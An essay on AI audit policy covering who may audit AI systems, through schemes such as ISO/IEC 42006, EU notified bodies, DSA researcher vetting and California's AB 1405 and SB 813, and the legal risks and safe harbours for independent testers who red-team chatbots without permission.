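Screening may also make compulsory audits easier to pass into law. California's laws on frontier AI (SB 53) and companion chatbots (SB 243) both took effect without the independent audits that earlier drafts had required, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The committee thought the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit and by what standards. It quoted a letter from four industry groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, which argued that an auditor's professional standards and certification may matter even more than being a third party. The groups were opposing a bill that would have set up a public list of auditors, so they may have wanted to avoid audits more than to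 improve them, but they were right that the standards were missing.

### ISO/IEC 42006 and the bodies that certify management

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, including its policies, risk assessments and division of responsibilities. A company can hire a certification body to check that it complies. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for those certification bodies. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for certifying management systems, and adds requirements specific to AI, such as what auditors must know about the technology.

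A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, can then assess the certification body. For the hiring tool, UKAS would check the certification body, the certification body would check how the vendor manages AI, and the vendor would check the tool, so nobody outside the vendor would have to test it on résumés. Under its contract with the vendor, the certification body gets access to the documents, records and staff it needs to judge the management system, but no general right to the model's weights.

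An accountancy firm with a certification business could pass this test, and it might hire the professors as technical experts. The charity and the newspaper would have no reason to apply, since they don't sell certificates. That does them little harm as long as courts and customers also take other kinds of audit seriously. The scheme is voluntary, so a firm without accreditation can still sell a certificate, and buyers have to check that the certifier is accredited.

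### The EU's notified bodies

Notified bodies under the EU's AI Act can assess certain high-risk systems before they go on sale. A national authority first assesses the organisation and notifies the European Commission. The body must be independent of the companies it assesses and of their competitors, and it may not sell them consultancy. It also needs liability insurance, secure handling of confidential material and enough permanent staff with the right expertise.

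Notified bodies matter mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices. A face recognition vendor can check its own system if it has fully applied the EU's official technical standards. Otherwise, it must use a notified body.

Where the Act requires a notified body, that body has good access, and can request the model itself if other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient. But the vendor generally chooses and pays the notified body. Gujarat also certified its pollution auditors, and they still filed false reports while factories could choose among them. Authorities that check a body's independence when it applies therefore have to keep checking after it has clients.

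The professors could in theory set up a notified body, but they would need insurance, permanent staff and a quality management system before taking on their first client, and the charity could hardly afford any of these.

### Vetting under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers use a platform's non-public data, without the platform's invitation, to study systemic risks such as harm to elections. The scheme does not cover hiring tools, but it is a useful trial of vetting because people have begun to use it.

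An application goes through these steps:

1. The researchers check whether public data would be enough, as Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* requires. Coimisiún na Meán is Ireland's media regulator.
2. They apply through an EU portal, either to the regulator in the country where the platform is based or to their own, which forwards the application, as Mondaq explains.
3. The regulator in the platform's country decides. For most of the largest platforms, this is Ireland.
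4. If it approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it does not have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information.
5. The platform provides the data, for example through a programming interface or a secure processing environment, according to HAKOM's *Verified Researchers and Data Access*. The regulator can end the access later if the researchers no longer meet the conditions.

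Applicants must justify a request for data they have never seen. Under the EU's detailed rules, available on EUR-Lex, platforms are therefore expected to publish catalogues of their data. A catalogue need not be complete, and researchers can request data that isn't in it.

#### An application that failed

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, describe what happened to their own application. Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar, from two Dutch universities, wanted to study how paid political content spread on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and received a rejection on 19 February 2026. They had failed on five of the seven points:

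| What applicants must show | Result for the TikTok application |
|---|---|
| Affiliation with a research organisation | Failed, because the documents were in the wrong language |
| Independence from commercial interests | Failed, with too little explanation |
| Who funds the research | Not among the failures they list |
| Data security and confidentiality | Failed, with too little proof |
| Need for the data and the time frames requested | Failed, with too little justification |
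| A purpose that the DSA recognises | Not among the failures they list |
| Free publication of the results | Failed, with too little on how they would protect personal data |

Two of the three applicants had taken part in a pilot on how to run the scheme, and all three worked full time at universities. If they could not prove that they were researchers, the test partly measured skill with official paperwork. They had applied to the Dutch regulator and expected Dutch law to govern the decision, but that regulator could give only a non-binding opinion, and Ireland decided under Irish law.

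Goanta and Iamnitchi still defend strict safeguards, because the data could expose serious weaknesses in European society. They advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. That is sensible advice for a large university, and it shows how much institutional support an applicant needs.

A Commission official said that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by 20 May 2026 and that none had yet obtained any data, but that the process was improving (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). On 19 May, the Commission and national regulators had met the platforms to help get the first requests moving (European Commission, 2026, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*). It was too early to conclude that the vetting was too strict, but anyone who needed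 the data for an election that spring did not get it in time.

#### Journalists and non-profits

The research affiliation requirement decides most of the difficult cases. A non-profit can qualify if scientific research is its main purpose, and the DSA's introductory text says this can include civil society groups that do research to support a public interest mission. A charity that mainly campaigns or gives advice probably can't, even if it employs a good statistician. A newspaper can't qualify on its own, so its reporters would need to work with a university.

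A separate route covers data that is already public, such as posts and view counts. The conditions listed by the European Commission (2025) include independence from commercial interests, disclosure of funding, data security and a proportionate request, but not affiliation with a research organisation. The DSA explicitly includes researchers at non-profit bodies in this route. It doesn't mention journalists, and one who works for a commercial newspaper might struggle to meet the independence condition.

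Researchers apply for public data directly to the platform, so the platform is the first to decide whether they get it. The Commission can punish platforms that obstruct researchers, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for such obstruction. But public data doesn't include what the Dutch team most wanted to know, such as which posts users had reported and what rules the moderators followed.

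### Whom California's AB 1405 covers

California has gone further by restricting who may conduct certain AI audits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. From 1 January 2029, nobody may "offer, sell, or conduct a covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to the bill text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

The law therefore bars unregistered people only from "covered" audits, although some reports omit this limit. The act defines covered audits as those "to assess internal controls, processes, or systems" that an organisation has put in place for an AI system and needs in order to comply with state law. An accountancy firm would have to register before checking whether the vendor's bias controls met a requirement of California law. The charity could probably still send the tool 1,000 pairs of résumés without registering,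 because it would be testing the tool's decisions and not the vendor's controls. Buolamwini and Gebru's tests of face recognition would probably fall outside the definition for the same reason.

Some cases are harder to classify. California law requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who talk about suicide. A university team that tests whether the protocol works is arguably assessing a system that the company needs for legal compliance. A newspaper that obtains internal documents and concludes that a company's child safety controls break state law comes even closer to meeting the definition. The act doesn't define "audit" or exempt academics, journalists or non-profits.

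The rest of the act suggests a narrower reading. It defines an "AI auditor" as someone who assesses a system "on behalf of a third party", and it assumes that the auditor will report to the organisation audited. A newspaper working for itself does neither. But the ban applies to any "person", not only to an "AI auditor", so read literally it would also stop a company's own staff from auditing its controls, and they could not register because they don't work for a third party. Lawmakers can hardly have intended that, so a court would probably limit the ban to people who audit for someone else.

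That would protect most journalism and academic research, but not everything universities and non-profits do. If a trade union hired the two professors to check whether an employer's controls complied with state law, they would be working on behalf of a third party and might need to register. A non-profit that conducts compliance audits for companies would certainly need to register.

The act sets no specific penalty for people who audit without registering. Its provisions on removal and referral to the Attorney General concern registered auditors. Other state laws might penalize them, and even a small legal risk could worry a charity that can't afford a lawyer. The agency can write regulations before 2029 and could use them to state that research, journalism and testing on one's own behalf are not covered audits.

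#### What registration checks

To register, an applicant supplies its contact details, any certifications it holds, a description of its services in up to 500 words, and its standard audit procedure. It does not have to pass an exam or have a minimum amount of experience. The state must say on its website that registration is not an endorsement.

Stricter rules apply once the auditor is working. It needs a team with the right skills, may not audit its own work, and may not have interests that would be expected to impair its judgement. It may not assign anyone who worked for the client on the matter under audit in the past 12 months. An earlier version of the act would have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit, but the final version only stops individuals from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit.

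The auditor's report must describe any important gaps in the access it had. This rule is valuable, but the report goes to the client, and the act does not require anyone to publish it. Registration also does not entitle an auditor to see anything. Access depends on the client or on another law, such as California's new SB 1119, which requires independent child safety audits of chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

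### SB 813 and the state's mark of expertise

Newsom signed SB 813 on the same day. It creates a more selective status, the independent verification organisation (IVO), a name the proposed FRONTIER Act also uses for the bodies it would license. The Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs by 1 January 2028. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant can assess risks, has sufficient technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is free from the client's control. Clients may pay an IVO at market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result.

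SB 813's definition of an AI auditor includes academic institutions and non-profits, so both can apply to become independent verification organizations (IVOs). Developers do not have to hire an IVO, and IVO status carries no right of access. It works as a quality mark, which a university laboratory might use to persuade a cautious developer to grant it access.

WilmerHale counts California as the third state with a law on independent verification, after Connecticut and Virginia. OpenAI and Anthropic supported both California acts, according to MLex (2026). Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared a separate California regime while national and international standards were still developing.

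The European and Californian schemes compare like this:

| Scheme | Who decides | What it checks | What follows | Who is unlikely to pass or apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42006 | National accreditation body | Knowledge of AI, procedures, impartiality | Credibility as a certifier; access by contract | Groups that don't sell certificates |
| EU notified bodies | National authority | Staff, independence, insurance, confidentiality | Power to assess some high-risk systems, with access to data and sometimes the model | Small groups without permanent experts |
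| DSA vetting | Regulator in the platform's country | Affiliation, independence, security, need for the data | Non-public data for one project | Newspapers and most campaign groups |
| California's AB 1405 | State agency | Basic information at first, then conduct | Permission to conduct covered audits | Groups that can't afford the fee |
| California's SB 813 | State agency | Expertise, staff, independence | A quality mark | New teams without a record |

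Only the two EU schemes established in law give a successful applicant a legal route to evidence. A scheme that restricts who may audit without granting access mainly protects clients from bad auditors, and does not help a good auditor whom the developer refuses to admit.

### What narrowing can cost

A test of research affiliation like the EU's would have excluded ProPublica's reporters on COMPAS and the ACLU's face recognition testers. Neither group needed a certificate, because ProPublica used public records and the ACLU bought the service. Exclusion would matter more if companies moved more of their systems out of public reach, or if courts and regulators started to ignore findings from anyone without a certificate. Different groups ask different questions, and those of the excluded groups would then go unexamined.

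Fees can exclude people even when the test is easy. In August 2025 the state agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year (Senate Committee on Appropriations, *AB 1405*, 2025). The final act lets the agency charge up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If that cost were $5 million a year, split equally, each auditor would pay $50,000 a year if there were 100 of them, or $5,000 if there were 1,000. A large accountancy firm could easily pay either amount, but even $5,000 might deter a two-person non-profit. The agency could lower fees if the legislature covered part of the cost, or it could base them on each auditor's revenue.

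Established firms may also find the rules easier to follow. Under AB 1405, licensed accountants must still register, but they satisfy the act's independence rules by following their own profession's standards. If the agency decides that an accountant has broken the act, the California Board of Accountancy investigates. This is defensible because accountants already have detailed rules and a board that can discipline them. But those rules were developed for checking financial accounts, and knowing them does not prepare an accountant to find age bias in a model. SB 813 requires the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, which could give the same firms another advantage.

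Companies could also use a certificate to limit their liability. The March 2025 version of SB 813 would have given civil immunity for harm caused by a model that a private body had certified, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). Another draft, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have made courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. A developer would then have had a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier, and an injured person would have had to challenge an audit they might never have seen.

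The final act drops both ideas and makes an audit under a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for harm. This seems about right, because a careful audit is some evidence that a company was careful, but the victim's lawyer can still show that the auditor had too little access or asked the wrong question.

### New York City as a test

New York City's Local Law 144 requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools but involves almost no screening of auditors. The auditor must be able to exercise impartial judgement. It cannot have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and it cannot work for the employer or vendor during the audit or have a material financial interest in either. The city does not require auditors to pass an exam or register. The New York audits have still been weak, which suggests that narrow entry is not the main cause of weak audits.

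*Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, examined how employers responded to the law. Acting as job applicants, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6 per cent) and the required notices to applicants from 13 (3.3 per cent).

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used an automated tool, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision. An employer can make that judgement privately, so an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer broke the law. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance".

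Licensing the auditors would not have produced the missing reports, and it would have done little about the questions the audits left out. A list of required questions can narrow an audit as much as a list of approved auditors can, and the city's rules left out age before any auditor applied for the work. An auditor could still calculate a ratio for older applicants, but the employer had no duty to pay for it or publish it.

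New York's experience also offers some support for screening. For *Auditing Work*, Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the law and found that it did not define an independent auditor clearly enough. Auditors, vendors and employers had to work out the meaning themselves, and all of them had a financial interest in how it was defined.

Skill matters in enforcement as well. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reviewed how the city enforced the law. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. People can miss problems even when they look at the right evidence, so it is reasonable to want proof of competence from anyone whose approval carries legal weight.

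But the students had no certificate, and they produced the clearest evidence that applicants were not getting the information the law promised. A rule allowing only registered auditors to investigate compliance could have prevented their study. This is a good reason for California's agency to define a covered audit before its ban takes effect.

### Tiers, standards boards and room for the uncertified

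Tiered certification can reduce the damage by requiring more proof only as an auditor's power or access grows. California already has a simple form of it, with basic registration for compliance audits and a harder test for IVOs. But cautious clients may insist on the highest tier for everything. If an employer hired only IVOs to check its hiring tool, a competent university team with basic registration would gain nothing from registering. Laws that require an audit could prevent some of this by stating the lowest acceptable tier.

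Someone also has to write and update the tests. The June 2026 version of SB 813 would have given this work to a seven-member commission. Its members would have been one person from a large AI business, one from a small one, an academic, a representative of civil society, a representative of workers, and the head of the accountancy board and the Attorney General or their delegates. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about hospitals, banks, power grids and everything else that uses AI.

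A board can leave the technical drafting to specialists and still decide whether their draft covers the right harms. A member who represented workers might well have asked why New York's audits left out age. A board could also inspect auditors' work after they pass the entry test, as the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does with financial auditors.

The final act has no commission and gives the work to the state agency, advised by working groups that must include engineers from competing AI companies and experts in AI safety. The agency is to consult consumer, labour and civil society groups "as appropriate", but the working groups need not include them. Engineers from rival companies may spot one another's self-serving arguments, though they share an interest in cheap and predictable audits. The agency can add other members, and it should include some people who have been subject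 to an automated decision.

Funding could open these schemes to more applicants than any change to the criteria. Anthropic's policy framework, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, suggests public or pooled funding for evaluators and support for new organisations that want to become evaluators. For the DSA, a shared secure computing facility would also help, because small non-profits would not each have to build their own. Regulators could also check eligibility before asking for a full security plan, in which case the Dutch team might have learned within a week or two that its documents were in the wrong language.

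Groups that can't pass the screening can get access most quickly by working with one that can. But if the charity for older workers relied on the professors for access, the professors could drop a question that bored them or upset their university. The charity should therefore get its right to the results in writing before the application goes in.

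## What protects people who test without permission

A charity that can't qualify for official access and has no university partner can still test whatever a company offers to the public, but the company can close the charity's account or sue. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed auditors immunity, and the Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a right to data, but neither protects a reporter who opens an ordinary account and tries to make a chatbot misbehave.

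### Terms of service and account bans

Anyone who opens an account accepts the company's terms of service, a contract that normally includes a policy on forbidden uses. Companies write these policies to stop abuse, but the policies also apply to testers. To find out whether a chatbot will write racist insults, a tester has to ask for some, which breaks the policy. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Midjourney, among others, prohibited much of this work, including attempts to get past safeguards.

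"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public interest research. It withholds most details to protect the researchers, but describes one case at Midjourney. The artist Reid Southen, working with the writer Gary Marcus, found that Midjourney's image generator could reproduce copyrighted images. The company repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon ran to hundreds of dollars, and it banned his credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open a new account. Southen is a co-author of the paper, so this version of events comes from one side of the dispute.

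It is harder to tell how much research such bans prevent. Longpre and colleagues draw on informal conversations among people who do this testing. Some stick to milder prompts, or show their results only to close contacts, because they need the same accounts for other work. The conversations left out anyone the risk had deterred completely. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for such research, said that real examples of deterred research would help persuade lawmakers.

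Companies also ban people by mistake. On 23 October 2026 OpenAI closed the account of a security researcher known as log4j for "cyber abuse", and the researcher lost about $500 of credit. The researcher had been using OpenAI's tools to study the software in a Samsung television at home, and was not testing the AI itself. OpenAI restored the account 11 days later and apologised, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026). According to VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026), an OpenAI engineer called such blocks "mostly accidental". By then the ban had caused a public argument, and an unknown student might have waited much longer for an apology.

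### Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory

The best-known dispute of this kind involved Facebook. In 2020 Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and their colleagues at New York University asked volunteers to install a browser extension called Ad Observer. It copied the ads Facebook showed each volunteer and Facebook's explanation of why that person was seeing them. Reporters and other researchers could then study how political campaigns chose their audiences, which Facebook's public ad archive did not fully reveal.

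In October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election, Facebook told the team to stop because its terms banned automated data collection. The team carried on, and in August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, which also cut them off from other Facebook data they used to study misinformation. The company said it was protecting users' privacy, as an order from the Federal Trade Commission required. The FTC's Samuel Levine then wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

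Facebook had some reason to worry about privacy. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic's app had harvested data about millions of users, most of whom had never installed it. But the NYU team's volunteers had chosen to take part, and the team said it did not collect private information about anyone else. Facebook alone decided whether its privacy concern justified banning researchers who had criticised it, and it could enforce the ban by closing their accounts, without having to persuade a judge.

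### Anti-hacking law after *Van Buren*

The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), bans people from using a computer without authorisation or beyond what they are authorised to do. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies can sue. For years it was unclear whether breaking a website's terms also broke this law. If it did, an applicant who gave a false date of birth to test a hiring tool might have committed a federal crime.

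The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had used his valid login to look up a licence plate for money. The court ruled 6–3 that he had not exceeded his authorisation, because he was entitled to use that database, whatever his reason. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down. A tester who uses an ordinary account to ask a chatbot a forbidden question is in a similar position, because the company has granted access and objects only to how the tester uses it.

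But the court left open whether a contract can make access unauthorized, or only a technical barrier can. The legal risk is probably greater after a ban. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that the company Power Ventures broke the CFAA by continuing to collect data from Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. A tester who opens a second account after a suspension could face the same argument.

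People testing the hiring tool have a more helpful precedent in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), where researchers wanted to create fictitious profiles on job sites to test for discrimination. A federal judge in Washington ruled that breaking the sites' terms in this way would not be a crime under the CFAA, though other courts don't have to follow that decision.

In 2022 the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop companies from suing, and a test for age bias may not count as security research. Companies can also accuse testers of hacking without suing them. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, Longpre and colleagues note, OpenAI tried to get the case dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking. The lawsuit continued, but a local newspaper with one lawyer might have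 dropped its case.

### Copyright law and digital locks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans bypassing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the US Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions. An existing exemption covers security research, but it may not cover tests for bias and other harmful outputs. For the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to study bias in generative AI, and other supporters asked the Office to extend the proposed exemption to more kinds of harm.

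NTIA, a federal agency that the Office must consult, supported enabling this research. Opponents included the organisations behind the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They feared that a broad exemption would also cover disc players with AI in them.

The head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, called the research socially important but recommended refusing the exemption. Her reasoning, in U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), was that the companies' terms and their control of the platforms were blocking the research, and that section 1201 didn't appear to apply to what testers did:

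| What testers do | Why section 1201 probably does not apply |
|---|---|
| Open a new account after a ban | They log in with valid details, so they do not bypass the login system |
| Pause between queries to stay within a rate limit | They are complying with the limit |
| Write prompts that get past a model's safeguards | The safeguards do not lock anyone out of the model, since countless other prompts get through |

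Breaking into the login system would be different. Perlmutter also quoted a warning by Longpre and colleagues that legal protection does not prevent account suspensions, as evidence that an exemption would not solve the researchers' problem.

The Hacking Policy Council had asked the Office for this clarification. In the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, Geiger and Tanvi Chopra explain that testers threatened under section 1201 can now cite the decision. But they warn that the law probably still bans breaking encryption for AI research unrelated to security. The decision also doesn't stop a company from suing for breach of contract.

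The U.S. Copyright Office has begun another round of exemption reviews, and the protection for security research should continue. According to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Office intends to renew all but one of the existing exemptions, and the one in doubt concerns the repair of medical devices. The first comments on new exemptions are due on 7 December 2026.

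### A promise not to sue and a promise not to ban

A developer can choose whether to sue or ban a tester, so it can also promise to do neither. Longpre and colleagues ask developers to make both promises publicly.

Under the legal safe harbour, a developer would not sue or threaten to sue anyone who tested its systems in good faith and followed its published rules. It would treat the research as authorised under the CFAA, make no claim under section 1201, and waive any contract terms that forbade the test. If someone else sued the tester, the developer would make it known that the tester had acted in good faith.

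The tester would also have duties, including testing only the systems the developer has listed, not harming users or disrupting the service, and stopping if a test exposes private data. They would need to report flaws promptly and keep sensitive details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

Under the technical safe harbour, the developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith testers' accounts, and could not restrict research because the results might embarrass it. Testers who lost an account anyway could appeal, and the developer would restore it if their research had followed the rules.

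A tester's protection depends largely on who decides what counts as good faith. In early 2024 Meta and Anthropic had safe harbours for security research but reserved "sole discretion" to decide this. Longpre and colleagues consider it essential to end that discretion, because a developer could use it to withdraw protection from anyone who found something embarrassing. If the developer sued, a court would judge whether the tester had kept to the rules.

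Two arrangements have been suggested to protect testers from account bans. Universities, non-profits or public bodies could approve testers in advance, give them access keys that the developer could trace, and take responsibility for any misuse. This could admit many more people, but a developer might accept only friendly organisations as partners. Alternatively, the developer could run a transparent appeals process, ideally with independent reviewers.

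Neither promise can protect a tester from criminal law. In some places it is a crime to make a model generate certain images, whatever the purpose, so only a government can protect testers there. A developer also can't make promises for other companies. Even if the hiring tool's vendor adopted both safe harbours, the employer could still object to 1,000 invented applicants on its own website unless it made the same promises.

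### What developers offer, and whether journalists are covered

When Longpre and colleagues compared company policies in March 2024, the safe harbours mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account. They did not cover a tester who got a chatbot to produce hate speech or misinformation. Midjourney and Inflection had no safe harbour at all. OpenAI went furthest, extending its protection to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the researchers' proposal, though it remained unclear exactly what these terms covered.

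Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have since made a stronger promise. They agree not to retaliate legally or technically against independent evaluators they give research access, as long as those evaluators meet conditions such as not misusing users' data. The developer can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. But the promise protects evaluators the developer has admitted, so it does little for people who test without permission. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still urging developers to publish explicit permission to test and to promise not to retaliate against researchers who find flaws.

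Journalists have the least certain protection. OpenAI's reference to "academic" research does not obviously cover a newspaper's work, although a reporter might count as doing vulnerability research. The safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues propose would cover anyone who followed the rules. Farid Johnson writes in *Responsible AI Regulation Supporting Independent Researchers* that the Knight First Amendment Institute has long wanted protection for both journalists and researchers who study online platforms.

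Rules borrowed from computer security would suit reporters badly. If a newspaper found that a chatbot was encouraging teenagers to starve themselves, waiting 90 days to publish under those rules would leave parents uninformed. That delay makes sense for a flaw that an attacker could exploit, but is much harder to justify when publication would mainly warn people. A safe harbour for testing would also not protect a reporter who relied on leaked documents.

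### Could bad actors pose as researchers?

Longpre and colleagues argue that protection should depend on what people do, not on their credentials, an idea they take from a 2022 proposal by Alex Abdo and colleagues for research on social media. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack can claim to be testing whether the model refuses, but using the model's answer in an attack would break the rules, so the criminal would have no protection.

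This reply works well for lawsuits. A court looks at what has already happened and can ask whether the defendant reported the flaw or sold it, so a criminal would gain nothing by claiming to be a researcher.

It works less well for account bans, because the developer has to act before it knows what the person will do. A researcher and a criminal might type the same request for attack code. If the developer leaves both accounts open until it can investigate, the criminal may get the code first.

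An appeals process would also attract false claims. Suppose a developer closes 10,000 accounts for abuse and 50 of them belong to genuine testers. If one in 100 of the other account holders pretended to be a researcher, reviewers would receive about 150 appeals, a third of them genuine. Reviewers could check that many individually, using evidence such as a dated research plan or an earlier report to the developer. But a rule that automatically restored every account whose owner claimed to be a researcher would readmit about 100 people who had abused the service.

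How a developer should respond depends on the possible harm. If a tester is looking for racial bias or copied artwork, a few more bad outputs would do little damage, so the developer could leave the account open while it investigates. For tests involving biological weapons or cyberattacks, it seems reasonable to suspend the account first and review it quickly, or to require approval in advance. Credentials would then matter again for the most dangerous tests, but most of the work discussed in the case for wider access would remain open to anyone who follows the rules.

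Brundage and colleagues propose a similar safe harbour, aimed more at formal safety assessments. It too would protect testers from both lawsuits and account bans if they followed published rules. Testers would have to show that they had done so, if necessary after a dispute had begun. The main difference is that Longpre and colleagues start from the practices of security researchers, while Brundage and colleagues suggest drawing the rules from best practices set by the body that would oversee professional auditors. An audit firm could easily follow those, but a charity might struggle if they required the paperwork of a full audit. A developer could avoid this by setting simpler rules for people who use only its public product.

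### Where to report a flaw

Testers who are safe from bans and lawsuits still need somewhere to send their findings. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind told the 2024 workshop that security testers have standard procedures for reporting what they find, but that in AI research he wrote a paper and put it online. It can also be unclear whom to tell. If five vendors build hiring tools on the same language model and a tester finds age bias in one of them, the cause may be that vendor's own settings or the model all five use.

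In 2025 Longpre and 33 co-authors proposed a flaw-reporting system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) explains that testers would fill in a standard form that helps the developer reproduce the flaw and judge its urgency. A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass reports to other companies whose systems might have the same flaw, and would keep a public record of flaws and what developers did about them. Longpre said that people at the time either emailed a developer privately and heard no more, or posted the flaw on social media.

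A public list of unfixed flaws could help attackers, so the centre would have to delay some entries. The centre would also need staff who could recognise false or trivial reports, especially if testers began using AI to write them. The proposal renews the call for legal and technical safe harbours, because without them a tester who filled in the form might be giving the developer a signed admission of having broken its terms. If safe harbours were in place and the developer later closed the tester's account, the tester could use the dated form as evidence of good faith.
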